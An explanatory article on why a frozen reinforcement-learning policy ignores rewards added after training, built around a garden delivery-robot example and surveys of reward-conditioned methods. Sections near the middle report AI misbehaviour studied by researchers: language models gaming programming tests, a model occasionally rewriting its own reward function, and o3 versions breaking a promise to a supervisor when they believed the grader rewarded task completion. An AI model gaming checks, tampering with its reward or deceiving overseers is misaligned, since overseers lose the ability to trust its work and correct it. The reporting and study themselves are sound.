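# Why a frozen policy cannot optimize a reward it never learned to respond to

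## What is a policy, and where does reward act on it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions by trial and error, using numerical rewards. Engineers use it to control robots, build programs that play games, and adjust language models after their first training on text. In many of these uses, a training algorithm changes the weights of a neural network (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) until the network's choices earn enough reward. The developers then stop the algorithm and copy the weights into a product. Whether a new reward can steer the finished product as reward steered the training depends on where the reward enters the system. It is easy to assume that it can, because people commonly describe the agent as "maximizing reward" both during training and afterward.

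The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* presents it as a loop between an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, everything outside the agent. At time step t, the agent receives a representation of the environment's state, Sₜ, and uses it to select an action, Aₜ. One step later, the agent receives a numerical reward, Rₜ₊₁, and the next state, Sₜ₊₁.

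A state describes the situation completely enough that knowing more about the past would not help predict what happens next. An observation is the part of the state that the agent receives, such as a camera image, a position reading, or a paragraph of text. The two can differ, since a camera does not show what is behind a hedge, but they are the same in the example below.

A policy is a rule that maps an observation to probabilities over actions. It is usually written π(a | s, θ), the probability of action a in state s when the network has weights θ. "Always go left" and "toss a coin" are both policies. A policy is frozen when its weights no longer change, though its actions can still vary with its inputs.

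The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each step of behaviour. What the designer usually cares about is the sum over a whole episode, such as one game or one delivery. That sum is the return:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less, except at γ = 1, where the return is a plain sum of the rewards. An action value, or Q-value, is the expected return from taking a particular action in a particular state and then following a particular policy.

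### A robot at a junction

A delivery robot stands at a junction in a garden with a parcel for the house. It can follow the paving, which takes four steps, or take a shorter route of two steps, first to a midpoint beside a flower bed and then across the bed to the door. At the midpoint it can also turn back to the junction. Each step gives a reward of −1, delivery adds 10, and there is no discounting.

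The easiest way to find the action values is to start at the door and work backwards.

| Place | Action | Calculation | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | Cross the flower bed and deliver | −1 + 10 | 9 |
| Junction | Short route | −1 + 9 | 8 |
| Junction | Long route | −4 + 10 | 6 |
| Midpoint | Turn back | −1 + 8 | 7 |

The value of turning back, in the last row, depends on what the robot does next, because an action value assumes that the robot follows its policy after the action. The best policy here takes the short route, so the robot walks back, returns to the junction and crosses the bed. That is three steps and a delivery, which gives −3 + 10 = 7. Under a policy that always took the long route from the junction, turning back would be worth only −1 + 6 = 5. An action value therefore depends on both the policy and the reward function, and a change in either can make it out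 of date.

Given these four numbers, the robot goes straight across the flowers, because 8 is higher than 6 at the junction and 9 is higher than 7 at the midpoint.

### Two rules that turn reward into behaviour

Before training, the robot has none of these numbers. Most methods for learning them, or for learning the behaviour without them, derive from two basic learning rules.

The first adjusts the policy directly. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a class of such methods under the name REINFORCE. In its common modern form the robot completes an episode, and then, for each action it took, the algorithm changes the weights by

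θ ← θ + α · Gₜ · ∇ ln π(Aₜ | Sₜ, θ)

Here α is the step size, a small positive number. The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more likely. The return Gₜ sets how far to move, and a negative return reverses the direction. Reward appears in the rule only through Gₜ.

To see how the rule works, suppose the policy at the junction has only two weights, one for each route. A softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each weight and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The weights start equal, so the robot initially takes each route half the time. Suppose also that α is 0.1 and that the robot already crosses the bed whenever it reaches the midpoint.

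Suppose the robot takes the short route and earns 8. The gradient is +0.5 for the short route's weight and −0.5 for the other, so the first weight rises by 0.1 × 8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the second falls by 0.4. The probability of the short route rises from 0.50 to 0.69. If the robot had taken the long route and earned 6, the probability of the long route would have risen to about 0.65. Any positive return makes the route just taken more likely, even if it was the worse choice. The short route still gains on average because its higher return produces a larger update. Since both routes are equally likely at first, the expected change in its weight on the first trip is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.3 = +0.05.

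That +0.05 equals the step size times the slope of the expected return with respect to the weight (0.1 × 0.5). Williams showed that the adjustments in REINFORCE lie along the gradient of expected reinforcement, in tasks with immediate reward and in certain limited kinds of task with delayed reward. So the rule can climb towards higher expected reward using only the rewards it receives, without a formula for the reward function.

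Practitioners usually subtract a baseline from the return to make learning steadier. With a baseline of 7, the short route counts as +1 and the long route as −1, and a trip on either route raises the short route's weight by 0.05. Many later algorithms train a second network to estimate the baseline. This network also learns from rewards, but the policy does not use it to pick actions.

The other basic rule is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. It learns action values and lets the policy follow from them. After each single step from state S, by action A, to the next state S′, the algorithm changes one entry in its table:

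Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [ R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A) ]

The bracket compares the old entry with a new estimate of the same quantity, which is the reward R just received plus the best value available from the next state. The update moves the entry part of the way towards the new estimate. Reward enters only as the R in the bracket.

The robot can start with a table of zeros. Because its garden has no randomness, it can safely use a step size of 1, so each update replaces the old entry with the new estimate. The first crossing of the flower bed ends the episode with a reward of −1 + 10, and the entry for crossing becomes 9. On the next trip, the step from the junction to the midpoint earns −1 and leads to a place worth 9, so the entry for the short route becomes 8. If the robot later turns back at the midpoint, that entry becomes −1 + 8 = 7. The long route takes four trips to settle because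 the value of the delivery moves back only one step per trip: 9 for the last step, then 8, then 7, and finally 6 at the junction.

Once all the entries are right, the bracket is zero wherever the robot goes. For the short route, it is −1 + 9 − 8 = 0. The algorithm is still running, but the table no longer changes because the rewards match what the entries predict. A frozen table stays the same whatever rewards arrive, because nobody is running the update. An outside observer can't tell the two apart while the reward function stays the same.

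### What runs after deployment

A deployed network needs only its forward pass to act. It takes the observation as a list of numbers, combines them with its weights layer by layer, and outputs a score for each action. The software then samples an action according to the scores or takes the one with the highest score. The policy, π(a | s, θ), depends on the observation s and the weights θ, but not on the reward R. An agent that learned by Q-learning also chooses actions without using R. It looks up or computes Q(s, a) for each available action and takes the action with the largest value. The robot at the junction compares 8 with 6. Those numbers summarize the rewards of past trips, and changing the reward rule now would not change them.

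An agent receives the reward for an action one step after choosing it, too late to affect that choice. The reward can affect the network's later choices only by changing the weights or by forming part of a later observation. Freezing the policy prevents the weights from changing, but the designer decides what the observations include. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* allows the state to include memory of past sensations, and a designer can also give the network its latest reward or a written description of the reward function. The network processes this input like any other, and its effect depends on how the network was trained to respond to such inputs. Some agents also run a separate search program that adds up predicted rewards before each move. In those agents, reward does affect the choice, because an engineer built a calculation that uses it.

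The standard diagram of reinforcement learning, which the same chapter reproduces, has an arrow labelled "reward" running into the agent. The agent in that diagram includes both the learner and the decision maker, and the reward goes to the learner. A company that ships a frozen policy ships only the decision maker, so the shipped system has no learner to receive the reward. The company also doesn't ship the reward function by default. The chapter places the computation of reward outside the agent, even when it physically happens inside the robot's body, because the reward defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will.

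The chapter also describes the reward signal as the designer's way of communicating to the agent what to achieve. Under the two rules above, this communication happens through the updates. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot arm earns +1 for each object it picks up and places, with a small penalty at each step for jerky motion. If the engineers include the penalty before training, it influences every update to the weights, and the arm can learn to move smoothly. Adding the penalty after training ends wouldn't change the weights, because there are no more updates.

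The owner of the delivery robot is in this second position. The robot has learned its four values and the developers have frozen it. The owner then looks at the flower bed and adds a penalty of 5 for crossing it:

new reward = old reward − 5 if the step crosses the flower bed
new reward = old reward otherwise

The new rule is an added reward, meaning a term that joins the reward function after training. (Penalties are negative rewards.) Writing the rule down doesn't change the entries 8, 6, 9 and 7, so by itself it leaves the robot on its old path.

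The owner's statement "We added a reward to the agent" could truthfully describe several ways of using the same −5 penalty. The monitoring software might now subtract 5 from the logged score of each trip across the flowers. The robot's observation, which the network takes as input, might have a new field for the size of the penalty. A separate program might check the network's output and block any action that leads over the bed. Or the developers might have switched the learning rule back on, with the new reward in place of R, so that the penalty changes the network's weights.

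## What happens when a reward is added after learning has stopped?

Suppose the owner installs the new rule only in the monitoring software, which adds up the rewards for each trip. The robot takes the same route as on its last delivery. It steps to the midpoint for −1 and then crosses the flower bed for −1 − 5 + 10 = 4, so the software logs a return of 3 instead of the previous 8. The long route would have earned 6, but the robot still follows its frozen table and takes the short one.

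Raising the penalty does not change the robot's behavior. With a penalty of 500, each trip would be logged as −492, and the robot would still walk over the flowers. The same is true of a neural network of any size, and a short proof shows why.

### The proof

A trajectory, written τ, is the complete record of an episode: the starting state, the first action, the next state, and so on to the end. Its probability is a product of factors:

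p(τ) = ρ(S₀) · π(A₀ | S₀, θ) · P(S₁ | S₀, A₀) · π(A₁ | S₁, θ) · P(S₂ | S₁, A₁) · …

Here ρ is the probability of starting in a given state, π is the policy, and P is the probability that the environment moves to a given next state after a given action. *Policy Gradient with Second Order Momentum* (2025) uses this standard formula to derive a training rule, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses it for language models. Reward is not one of the factors. Lambert defines the total reward separately, as a number computed from a trajectory.

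The expected return, J, is the average of the returns G(τ), with each trajectory weighted by its probability:

J = Σ p(τ) · G(τ)

Now suppose the owner adds a reward that comes to B(τ) over a whole trajectory. The expected return becomes

J_new = Σ p(τ) · [G(τ) + B(τ)] = J + Σ p(τ) · B(τ)

The probabilities p(τ) are the same in both formulas, so the added reward changes the values being averaged but not how often each trajectory happens.

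A policy that sometimes takes each route makes this easier to see. After its first REINFORCE update in the earlier example, the robot took the short route with probability 0.69. If the developers had frozen it at that point, the penalty would have had this effect:

| Trajectory | Probability | Old return | New return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, across the flower bed | 0.69 | 8 | 3 |
| Long route | 0.31 | 6 | 6 |
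| Average | | 7.38 | 3.93 |

The average falls by 3.45, which is the penalty of 5 multiplied by the robot's 0.69 crossings per trip. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the general version of this fact, that reward is linear in state-action visit counts. The expected return is the number of times the policy takes each action in each state, multiplied by the reward for that action and added up. A new reward function changes the rewards in this sum but not the counts.

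The old reward shaped these probabilities through θ, but θ has not been updated since the owner wrote the new reward. Some textbooks treat reward as part of the environment and define a joint probability for the next state and the reward. This makes no difference if the policy does not take the reward as input, because summing over the possible rewards gives the same P.

We can also think of a reward function as a ranking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses the return to represent the designer's preferences between distributions of trajectories. The penalty changes which distribution the owner prefers, but the robot still produces the same distribution as before.

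### What the proof assumes

The proof works only if every factor in p(τ) stays the same when the owner adds the reward. In practice, the added reward must not change five things.

| What must not change | How the −5 penalty could change it |
|---|---|
| Observations | The owner lays a sensor mat on the flower bed to detect crossings, and the robot's camera sees the mat. |
| Episode endings | The software ends the day's deliveries once the penalties reach 20. |
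| Memory | The robot stores each trip's score and feeds it to the network on the next trip. |
| Action selection | A separate program blocks any move that would incur the penalty. |
| Weights | The developers restart the learning rule with the new reward. |

The assumption about memory is only that the added reward does not change what the policy remembers. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* defines a policy as a function of the whole history of states and actions, and the proof also works for such a policy. The history contains no rewards, so a new reward function cannot alter it.

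A reward can change the behaviour of a policy with frozen weights if a program outside the policy uses the reward to rewrite one of the policy's inputs, so frozen weights alone do not satisfy the assumptions. In *Preference Goal Tuning*, Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024) studied two policies for the video game Minecraft that take a goal as input, written as a list of numbers. They froze the weights and had each policy play a task about a hundred times. They picked out the best and worst attempts, in some cases by their rewards, and adjusted the goal numbers to make the good attempts more likely and the bad ones less likely. Across 17 tasks, performance improved by an average of 72.0% for one policy and 81.6% for the other.

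A bad score can also lead people to step in. If the owner sees a row of 3s in the log and puts a fence around the flower bed, the robot's behaviour will change, but only because the owner changed the environment.

### Selected by a reward, scored by a reward, pursuing a reward

When people say that an agent "maximizes reward", they may mean any of three claims:

- **A reward selected the policy.** A training algorithm used the reward to set the weights. This is a claim about the policy's history.
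- **A reward scores the policy.** Someone applies a reward function to the policy's behaviour and adds up the results. Anyone can do this with any policy and any reward function, including one written years after training.
- **The policy pursues a reward.** The policy uses information about the reward to choose its actions, so different information would lead to different actions. This is a claim about what the network computes.

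Training selected the delivery robot's policy using the old reward, and the new reward now scores that policy. The robot pursues neither reward, since at the junction it only compares two stored numbers. Richard Ngo made a similar distinction in a reply to *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay discussed below. He separates the learning algorithm's target from the policy's target, and avoids the phrase "the agent's target" because "agent" could refer to either.

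A frozen policy can score well on a new reward by coincidence. Suppose the owner had started with a penalty of 1. The short route would earn 7, still more than the 6 for the long route, so the robot would get the best possible score even though the penalty had never affected its choice. The owner might conclude that the robot had weighed the penalty and decided the shortcut was worth it. With a penalty above 2, the long route would score higher, but the robot would still take the short one. If the owner instead added a bonus of 3 for fast deliveries, the robot's score would rise to 11 without any change in its behavior.

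How much luck this takes depends on how closely the two rewards agree. Skalse and colleagues call one reward function "unhackable" with respect to another if raising the expected return on the first can never lower the expected return on the second, and they show that this is a very strong condition. The two rewards in the garden don't meet it. As the policy moves from always taking the long route to always taking the short one, the old return rises from 6 to 8 while the new return falls from 6 to 3, so learning the original task better makes the robot do worse under the penalty. A frozen policy can still score well when the rewards disagree about other policies, as long as the new reward happens to be high for what it already does.

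Langosco and colleagues showed the same coincidence in a network trained to play the video game CoinRun. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Training had selected the policy because it earned a high coin reward, but the policy's behaviour depended on the direction and not on the coin.

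### Does training produce policies that pursue reward?

The proof applies to a policy after training has stopped. It does not show whether training on a reward tends to produce a policy that pursues reward, and researchers disagree about this.

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a trained policy generally does not optimize for reward. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward.

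Turner considers a person who trains a robot by pressing a reward button each time it puts trash in a can. Each update strengthens the computations the robot's network is running at the time, such as those for locating the trash and gripping it. Suppose the network later comes to represent that the button triggers the updates. Turner asks why the robot would then try to press the button itself, given that no past update strengthened any tendency to do so. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" suggests that the agent must like it.

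Turner argues that training for high reward selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for policies that seek reward. If the robot earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. He also points out that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans did not end up with this as their overriding aim.

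Some algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to converge on the best policy for their reward. Turner argues that these guarantees have little relevance to real agents because they require far more exploration than a real agent would do. For example, a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. Model-free methods do not use a model of the environment to predict the results of actions, so the essay does not cover agents that plan with predicted rewards.

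Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, restates the argument in more practical terms. The training program uses the reward to change the model's weights, but the model never receives the reward. Ringer compares this with asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only those that do. Repeating this eventually produces a dog that sits on command, even though no dog was ever rewarded with a biscuit.

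The comparison explains well why a reward need not be an incentive. But a network can learn about reward without ever seeing it. A language model, for example, may be trained on thousands of descriptions of how developers grade language models before it receives any reward. So Ringer's conclusion that a learned goal will obviously not be "get more reward" does not follow from the model never seeing the reward.

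### Replies to Turner and Ringer

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the main counterargument in a reply to Turner's essay. He argued that if a system understands the world well, a policy that chooses whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to score higher than one that tries to complete the task. Gradient descent should therefore favour the first policy over time.

Steven Byrnes answered that an agent might come to aim at the task early in training, while doing the task and getting reward still coincide. A capable agent could then avoid situations that would train it to want something else. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that this depends on when the two differ. If they differ only when the agent seizes control of its own reward, the agent can avoid doing so. But if human raters constantly make small mistakes, an agent can almost always get slightly more reward by working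 out what the rater will approve, and training will keep pushing it to do so. Most language model training looks more like Finnveden's second case, so Christiano's argument is stronger there than it is for the trash robot.

Another objection is that a simple training algorithm can produce a complicated network. REINFORCE does no planning, but it might train a network that plans internally, or one that learns from past rewards held in its memory. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, replied to Turner that the paper already contained Turner's basic point. It describes trained models that run their own optimization process, with an objective that can differ from the reward used to train them. We therefore can't tell from the training algorithm alone whether the finished network pursues reward. The proof still holds, because any planning inside the network is part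 of how it computes π.

By 2025, language models were cheating on programming tasks, for instance by writing code that returned the exact answers the tests expected instead of solving the problem. Developers called this "reward hacking", and many readers thought it refuted Turner. He replied in *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target* that the term covers two behaviours. In what he calls specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to produce a high-scoring output. In reward optimization, the model tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that computes it. Turner classed nearly all the known cases as specification gaming. He also cited an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

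He did withdraw his 2022 argument that reward-seeking would have to develop early in training, when a network knew nothing about reward. Language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did then, though he still does not expect it to arise spontaneously. One commenter doubted that the distinction mattered much after release, since a deployed model would presumably have no reward signal to overwrite. Another replied that it might have one if developers let models keep learning after release.

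### A policy that pursues reward still needs information

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) gives the best evidence so far that some networks do pursue reward. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, to see how much each version's behaviour depended on what it believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

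To find out, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. In a version from late in the run, the copy trained to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy trained to believe that the grader rewards honesty. In an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

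So the late version did adjust its behaviour to what it believed the grader wanted, and more training had strengthened this tendency. This counts against Ringer's conclusion and makes Turner's original prediction look too confident. The copy that had read that the grader rewards honesty usually sacrificed the task to keep its promise, which resembles the choice in Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. But Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, so the result does not show that the model would reliably make this choice elsewhere. They also do not distinguish between a model that values the grader's approval in itself and one that seeks it for some other purpose.

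In this experiment, behaviour changed although no real grader had changed. The researchers changed only what the models believed, by changing the weights. They did not put the grader's preferences in the prompt because the claims were false and often implausible, and they expected that a model might disbelieve them or recognize a test. Information in a prompt can sometimes be enough to change behaviour, though. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes asking a late version for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

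Suppose the delivery robot had a network like this, one that always picks the action it predicts its owner's reward function will score highest. Imagine two copies of the robot in identical gardens. In one garden, the owner has added the flower-bed penalty to a file that the robot never reads. At the junction, both networks have the same weights, memory and observation, so they perform the same calculation and give each route the same probability, with or without the penalty.

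The network could still choose the long route if it had learned that people usually dislike having their flowers trampled. In the garden with the penalty, this would earn 6 instead of 3. But the other copy would make the same choice and earn 6 in its garden, where the short route would have earned 8. To choose well in both gardens, the robot needs an input that differs between them, such as a sign beside the flower bed or the score from its last trip.

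## Is it enough to give the policy the new reward as an input?

Instead of putting up a sign, the owner could add the size of the penalty to the robot's observation. This number would be 0 in a garden without a penalty and 5 in this one. The two copies of the robot would then receive different inputs at the junction, but they would still choose the same route unless the network's weights made the choice depend on the new number.

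### Why a new input can do nothing

The first layer of a neural network multiplies each input by a set of weights and adds up the results. A network trained on 253 inputs has no weights for a 254th, so an engineer who adds that input has to choose starting values for its weights.

Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, started them at zero. The policy controlled the legs and waist of a simulated humanoid robot and had already trained for about 9,500 iterations. Bora now wanted it to follow leg movements supplied from outside, which took 21 more inputs. Starting again with a larger network would have thrown away what the robot had learned, so Bora kept the old weights, W, and added columns of zeros for the new inputs:

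[W 0] · [x, x_new] = W·x + 0·x_new = W·x

Here x stands for the old inputs and x_new for the new ones. The widened network had 274 inputs and reproduced the old network's actions to within 0.00001. Bora tested only one simulated robot with one training seed, but the equation holds for any network.

For Bora, this was the purpose of the method, since training could continue without disturbing the policy. But it is a problem for the garden owner, because the network multiplies the value in the new field by zero, whether the owner types 5 or 500.

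Only training can change those zeros. Bora gives the gradient for the new weights as

∂L/∂W_new = δ · x_newᵀ

L is the loss, which training reduces, and δ is the error signal that reaches the first layer. The gradient contains the new input as a factor, so the first update can move the weights away from zero if the input is not zero. If the input is zero throughout training, the gradient is also zero and the weights stay at zero. An engineer could easily cause this by adding a penalty field for future use and then training the robot only in gardens without penalties.

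Starting the new weights at small random values would not help. They would stay random while the input was held at zero, and when the owner later typed 5, the robot's preferences would shift in an arbitrary direction, perhaps towards the flowers.

The simple policy trained with REINFORCE earlier shows what the update does. Its scores were 0.4 for the short route and −0.4 for the long one, so it took the short route with probability 0.69. We can add a second weight for each route, starting at zero, that multiplies the penalty field. We then restart training with the penalty set to 5 in both the field and the reward, and a baseline of 4.5, halfway between the two returns of 3 and 6.

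Suppose the robot takes the short route. Subtracting the baseline from its return of 3 gives −1.5. The gradient is 0.31 for the short route's old weight and 0.31 × 5 = 1.55 for its new one. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight falls from 0 to −0.23, and the long route's new weight rises by the same amount. The robot now takes the short route with probability 0.17 when the field contains 5, and 0.67 when it contains 0. If the field had contained 0 during this trip, the new weights would have stayed at 0.

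The field must also vary during training, and the reward must vary with it. If the field always contained 5, the network could not separate the field's effect from that of a constant. If the field varied but the penalty did not, training would not teach the network to respond to the field.

### Training a policy to read the reward

Engineers therefore train a reward-conditioned policy on many versions of the reward and give it a description of the version in use each time. Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, do this without making the robot act under every version. They split the reward into components, such as forward progress and energy use, and write ψ for the numbers that determine how to combine them. Training then repeats five steps:

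1. The robot acts using the policy with ψ set to the original reward.
2. The program stores each step of experience, keeping the reward components separate.
3. The program picks a batch of stored steps and draws a value of ψ for each. By default, about half get the original ψ and the rest get alternatives. One way to make an alternative is to multiply each original weight by a random number between 0.25 and 4.
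4. The program recomputes the reward for each stored step using the ψ it drew.
5. The learning algorithm updates the policy and the action values with the recomputed rewards. Both networks take ψ as an input.

The robot can reuse stored experience this way because a step across the garden leads to the same place whatever reward the owner attaches to it. The Q-learning rule, for instance, needs the state, action, reward and next state, but not why the robot chose the action.

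In the garden, the components are the number of steps, whether the robot delivered the parcel, and whether it crossed the flower bed. If the penalty for crossing is w, a stored step from the midpoint to the door is worth 10 − 1 − w, which is 9 with no penalty, 8 with a penalty of 1, and 4 with a penalty of 5. The program can use a single crossing to train the policy for every penalty.

If training covers both routes and a range of penalties, the action values should approach these:

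| Penalty | Junction: short route | Junction: long route | Midpoint: cross | Midpoint: turn back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

At the junction, the robot should switch from the short route to the long one when the penalty passes 2. At the midpoint, it should still cross the bed until the penalty passes 4, because turning back takes extra steps. In the last row, the short route is worth 4, although crossing the bed earns only 3, because the best policy would turn back at the midpoint and use the paving. The network therefore has to learn how the penalty and the robot's position together determine the best action.

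If engineers now freeze this policy, the owner can still change the route by changing the number in the field. This does not contradict the earlier proof, because that proof assumes that adding a reward leaves the observations unchanged.

The method has limits when nobody planned for the new reward. If the robot had stored only the total reward for each step, the program could not tell which steps crossed the flowers, so it could not apply the penalty. The robot also needs experience of the long route, which it takes only when exploring once it has learned the original task. Recomputing rewards cannot supply trips it never made. Nauman and colleagues likewise warn that objectives may be hard to learn if they depend on states or actions that the original policy rarely visits.

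Multiplying the original weights also fails if the original penalty is zero, because it stays zero. The developers would have to explicitly include a flower-bed penalty among the training rewards. Nauman and colleagues' second method could do this. It scores stored experience with the reward functions of other tasks, such as standing or walking for a robot that is learning to run.

### Does the network use the input?

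Nauman and colleagues trained agents on 18 tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids, using the same set of rewards both with and without an input identifying the reward in use. Performance on the original task fell significantly without that input. Three different ways of supplying the information worked about equally well, so the network needed the information, but its format mattered little.

Suppose the garden robot trains with penalties of 0 and 5 equally often but cannot tell which is in use. Crossing the flower bed earns an average of (8 + 3) / 2 = 5.5, while the long route always earns 6, so its best policy is to take the long route every time, even when the flowers don't matter. A robot that can read the penalty earns 8 by crossing when the penalty is 0 and 6 by taking the long route when it is 5, for an average of 7.

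The ablation measured performance only on the original task, which was the main concern of Nauman and colleagues. Training on varied rewards improved it by about 10% across 23 tasks. They tested separately whether changing the input could steer a trained policy, using three simulated bodies:

- **Cheetah:** they requested running speeds from 0 to 12, where the original reward simply favoured speed.
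- **Hopper:** they requested standing heights from 0.30 to 0.70.
- **Humanoid:** they multiplied the cost of control effort by values from 0.0625 to 16.

The researchers changed only the reward input and kept the weights fixed. On the alternative objectives, the reward-conditioned agents scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.26 for agents trained on the original reward alone. The latter scored by coincidence. For example, an ordinary cheetah agent runs the same way whatever speed the researchers request, and sometimes the requested speed happens to match its own.

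Performance fell as the requests moved further from the original objective. A third group of agents also practised acting under the alternative rewards and had three times as much experience. These agents did somewhat better than the reward-conditioned agents, so part of the difficulty was probably a lack of experience, as with the robot that rarely takes the long route.

The researchers call this steering "zero-shot" because the agents needed no further training when the request changed. But the learning algorithm had already used the alternative rewards in its updates. The test shows that a policy can switch between rewards it trained on, which is easier than responding to a new kind of reward. In the main experiments, each version of the reward had its own learned code, so a version outside the training set had no code. For agents that learned from images, the researchers supplied the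 weights as plain numbers, which avoids this particular problem.

### Reward weights on a real robot

*PROMO* (Mousa, Rachman and colleagues, 2026) trains a walking policy whose input includes three weights, one each for following movement commands, keeping the body stable and saving energy. In simulation, it draws a set of weights for each run and rewards the robot according to them. The robot therefore gathers experience under many different priorities, which does not happen in the method of Nauman and colleagues.

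They then put the frozen policy on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and changed only the weights in its input. Compared with a balanced setting, the best results cut energy use relative to the work done by 30.4%, position error by 38.7% and the largest tilt of the body by 59.0%. These improvements came from different settings, so an operator could not have all of them at once. The researchers ran five trials per setting, which is enough to show a large effect but not how the robot would handle the range of conditions it might meet outside a test.

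The operator can choose only among the three priorities that the researchers built in. An operator who wanted the Go2 to keep off flowers, for example, would have no weight to adjust. Other parts of the reward, such as those for posture and the timing of footsteps, stayed fixed during training and have no input. The researchers fixed them deliberately because a robot needs to satisfy them to walk at all. In difficult simulated conditions, the robot fell in 6% of runs with this design and in up to 21.8% with alternative designs.

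Other parts of the training process must also allow for the changing priorities. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot policy with separate weights for moving and for protecting its load. Training programs often give a robot harder terrain once it travels far enough. A robot that prioritizes protecting its load moves cautiously and covers less ground, so such a program can make the terrain easier even when the robot is making progress.

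### Asking for a return is different

Some policies have an input that looks like a reward setting but specifies a target return. Such a policy learns to obtain different amounts of one fixed reward. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) uses its title term for these policies, so "reward-conditioned" can mean that a policy takes either a reward function or a target return as input.

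Decision Transformer (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known example. For each step in a recorded episode, the training program calculates the total reward from that step to the end. The network learns to predict the recorded action from this total and the recent states and actions. Poor episodes are useful too, since an episode that earned a total reward of 2 is a correct example of how to earn 2.

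At test time, the operator enters a target return. After each action, the program subtracts the reward received from the target and gives the network the result. Chen and colleagues trained a network on random walks through a graph, with a reward of −1 for each step before the goal. When they conditioned it on the highest possible returns, it produced shortest paths, although its training data included no expert demonstrations.

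Suppose the delivery robot learned in this way from trips under the old reward. A target of 8 produces the short route, because trips that earned 8 went that way. After the owner adds the penalty, a target of 8 still refers to the old reward, so the robot crosses the bed and the monitoring software logs a return of 3.

The owner might try a target of 6, the old return of the long route. But a robot that walks to the midpoint, turns back, and then returns to cross the bed also takes four steps and earns 6 under the old reward. A policy trained on both kinds of trip could choose either. The target specifies how much of the old reward to collect, but not whether to avoid the flowers.

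If the program subtracts the new reward from the target, the penalty does reach the network, but it raises the target. Suppose the flower bed covered the first half of the short route. With a target of 8, the robot would step onto it and receive −6, and its remaining target would rise to 14 to make up the loss. No trip in the network's training data had 14 left to earn, so its next action would be hard to predict. Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that their policies might or might not generalize to returns higher than those in the data.

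Target returns can also mislead a policy when luck affects the result, as *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows with a gambling example. Suppose the garden has a gate that is open half the time. The robot earns 9 if it finds the gate open, but if the gate is shut, it has to take a long detour and ends up with −1. Every trip that earned 9 used the gate, so a target of 9 sends the robot there each time. It earns 4 on average, half of what the short route would give under the old reward.

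Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved that these methods need stronger assumptions to find the best policy than methods that learn action values. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces the failures to a mismatch between the standard for selecting successful episodes and the designer's objective. It finds that when the two match, imitating success improves the policy cautiously, and the main risk is that behaviour changes too little. In the garden, they differ as soon as the owner adds the penalty, because the robot's examples of success were selected using the old reward.

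Keeping the objectives separate removes some of the ambiguity. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) trains policies that take a target return for each objective and a target number of steps. If the garden robot had recorded crossings as a separate objective, the owner could request a return of 6 under the old reward with no crossings, which rules out the trip that turns back. But the policy still would not use the penalty. The owner would have to work out that the short route is now worth 8 − 5 = 3 and the long route 6, and enter the target for the long route.

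### Searching for a better input

Other policies take a goal, such as an instruction or a video of the desired task, and an encoder turns it into a list of numbers called a goal vector. The vector has no field for a reward, but a separate program can use a reward to search for a better vector, as Preference Goal Tuning did in Minecraft.

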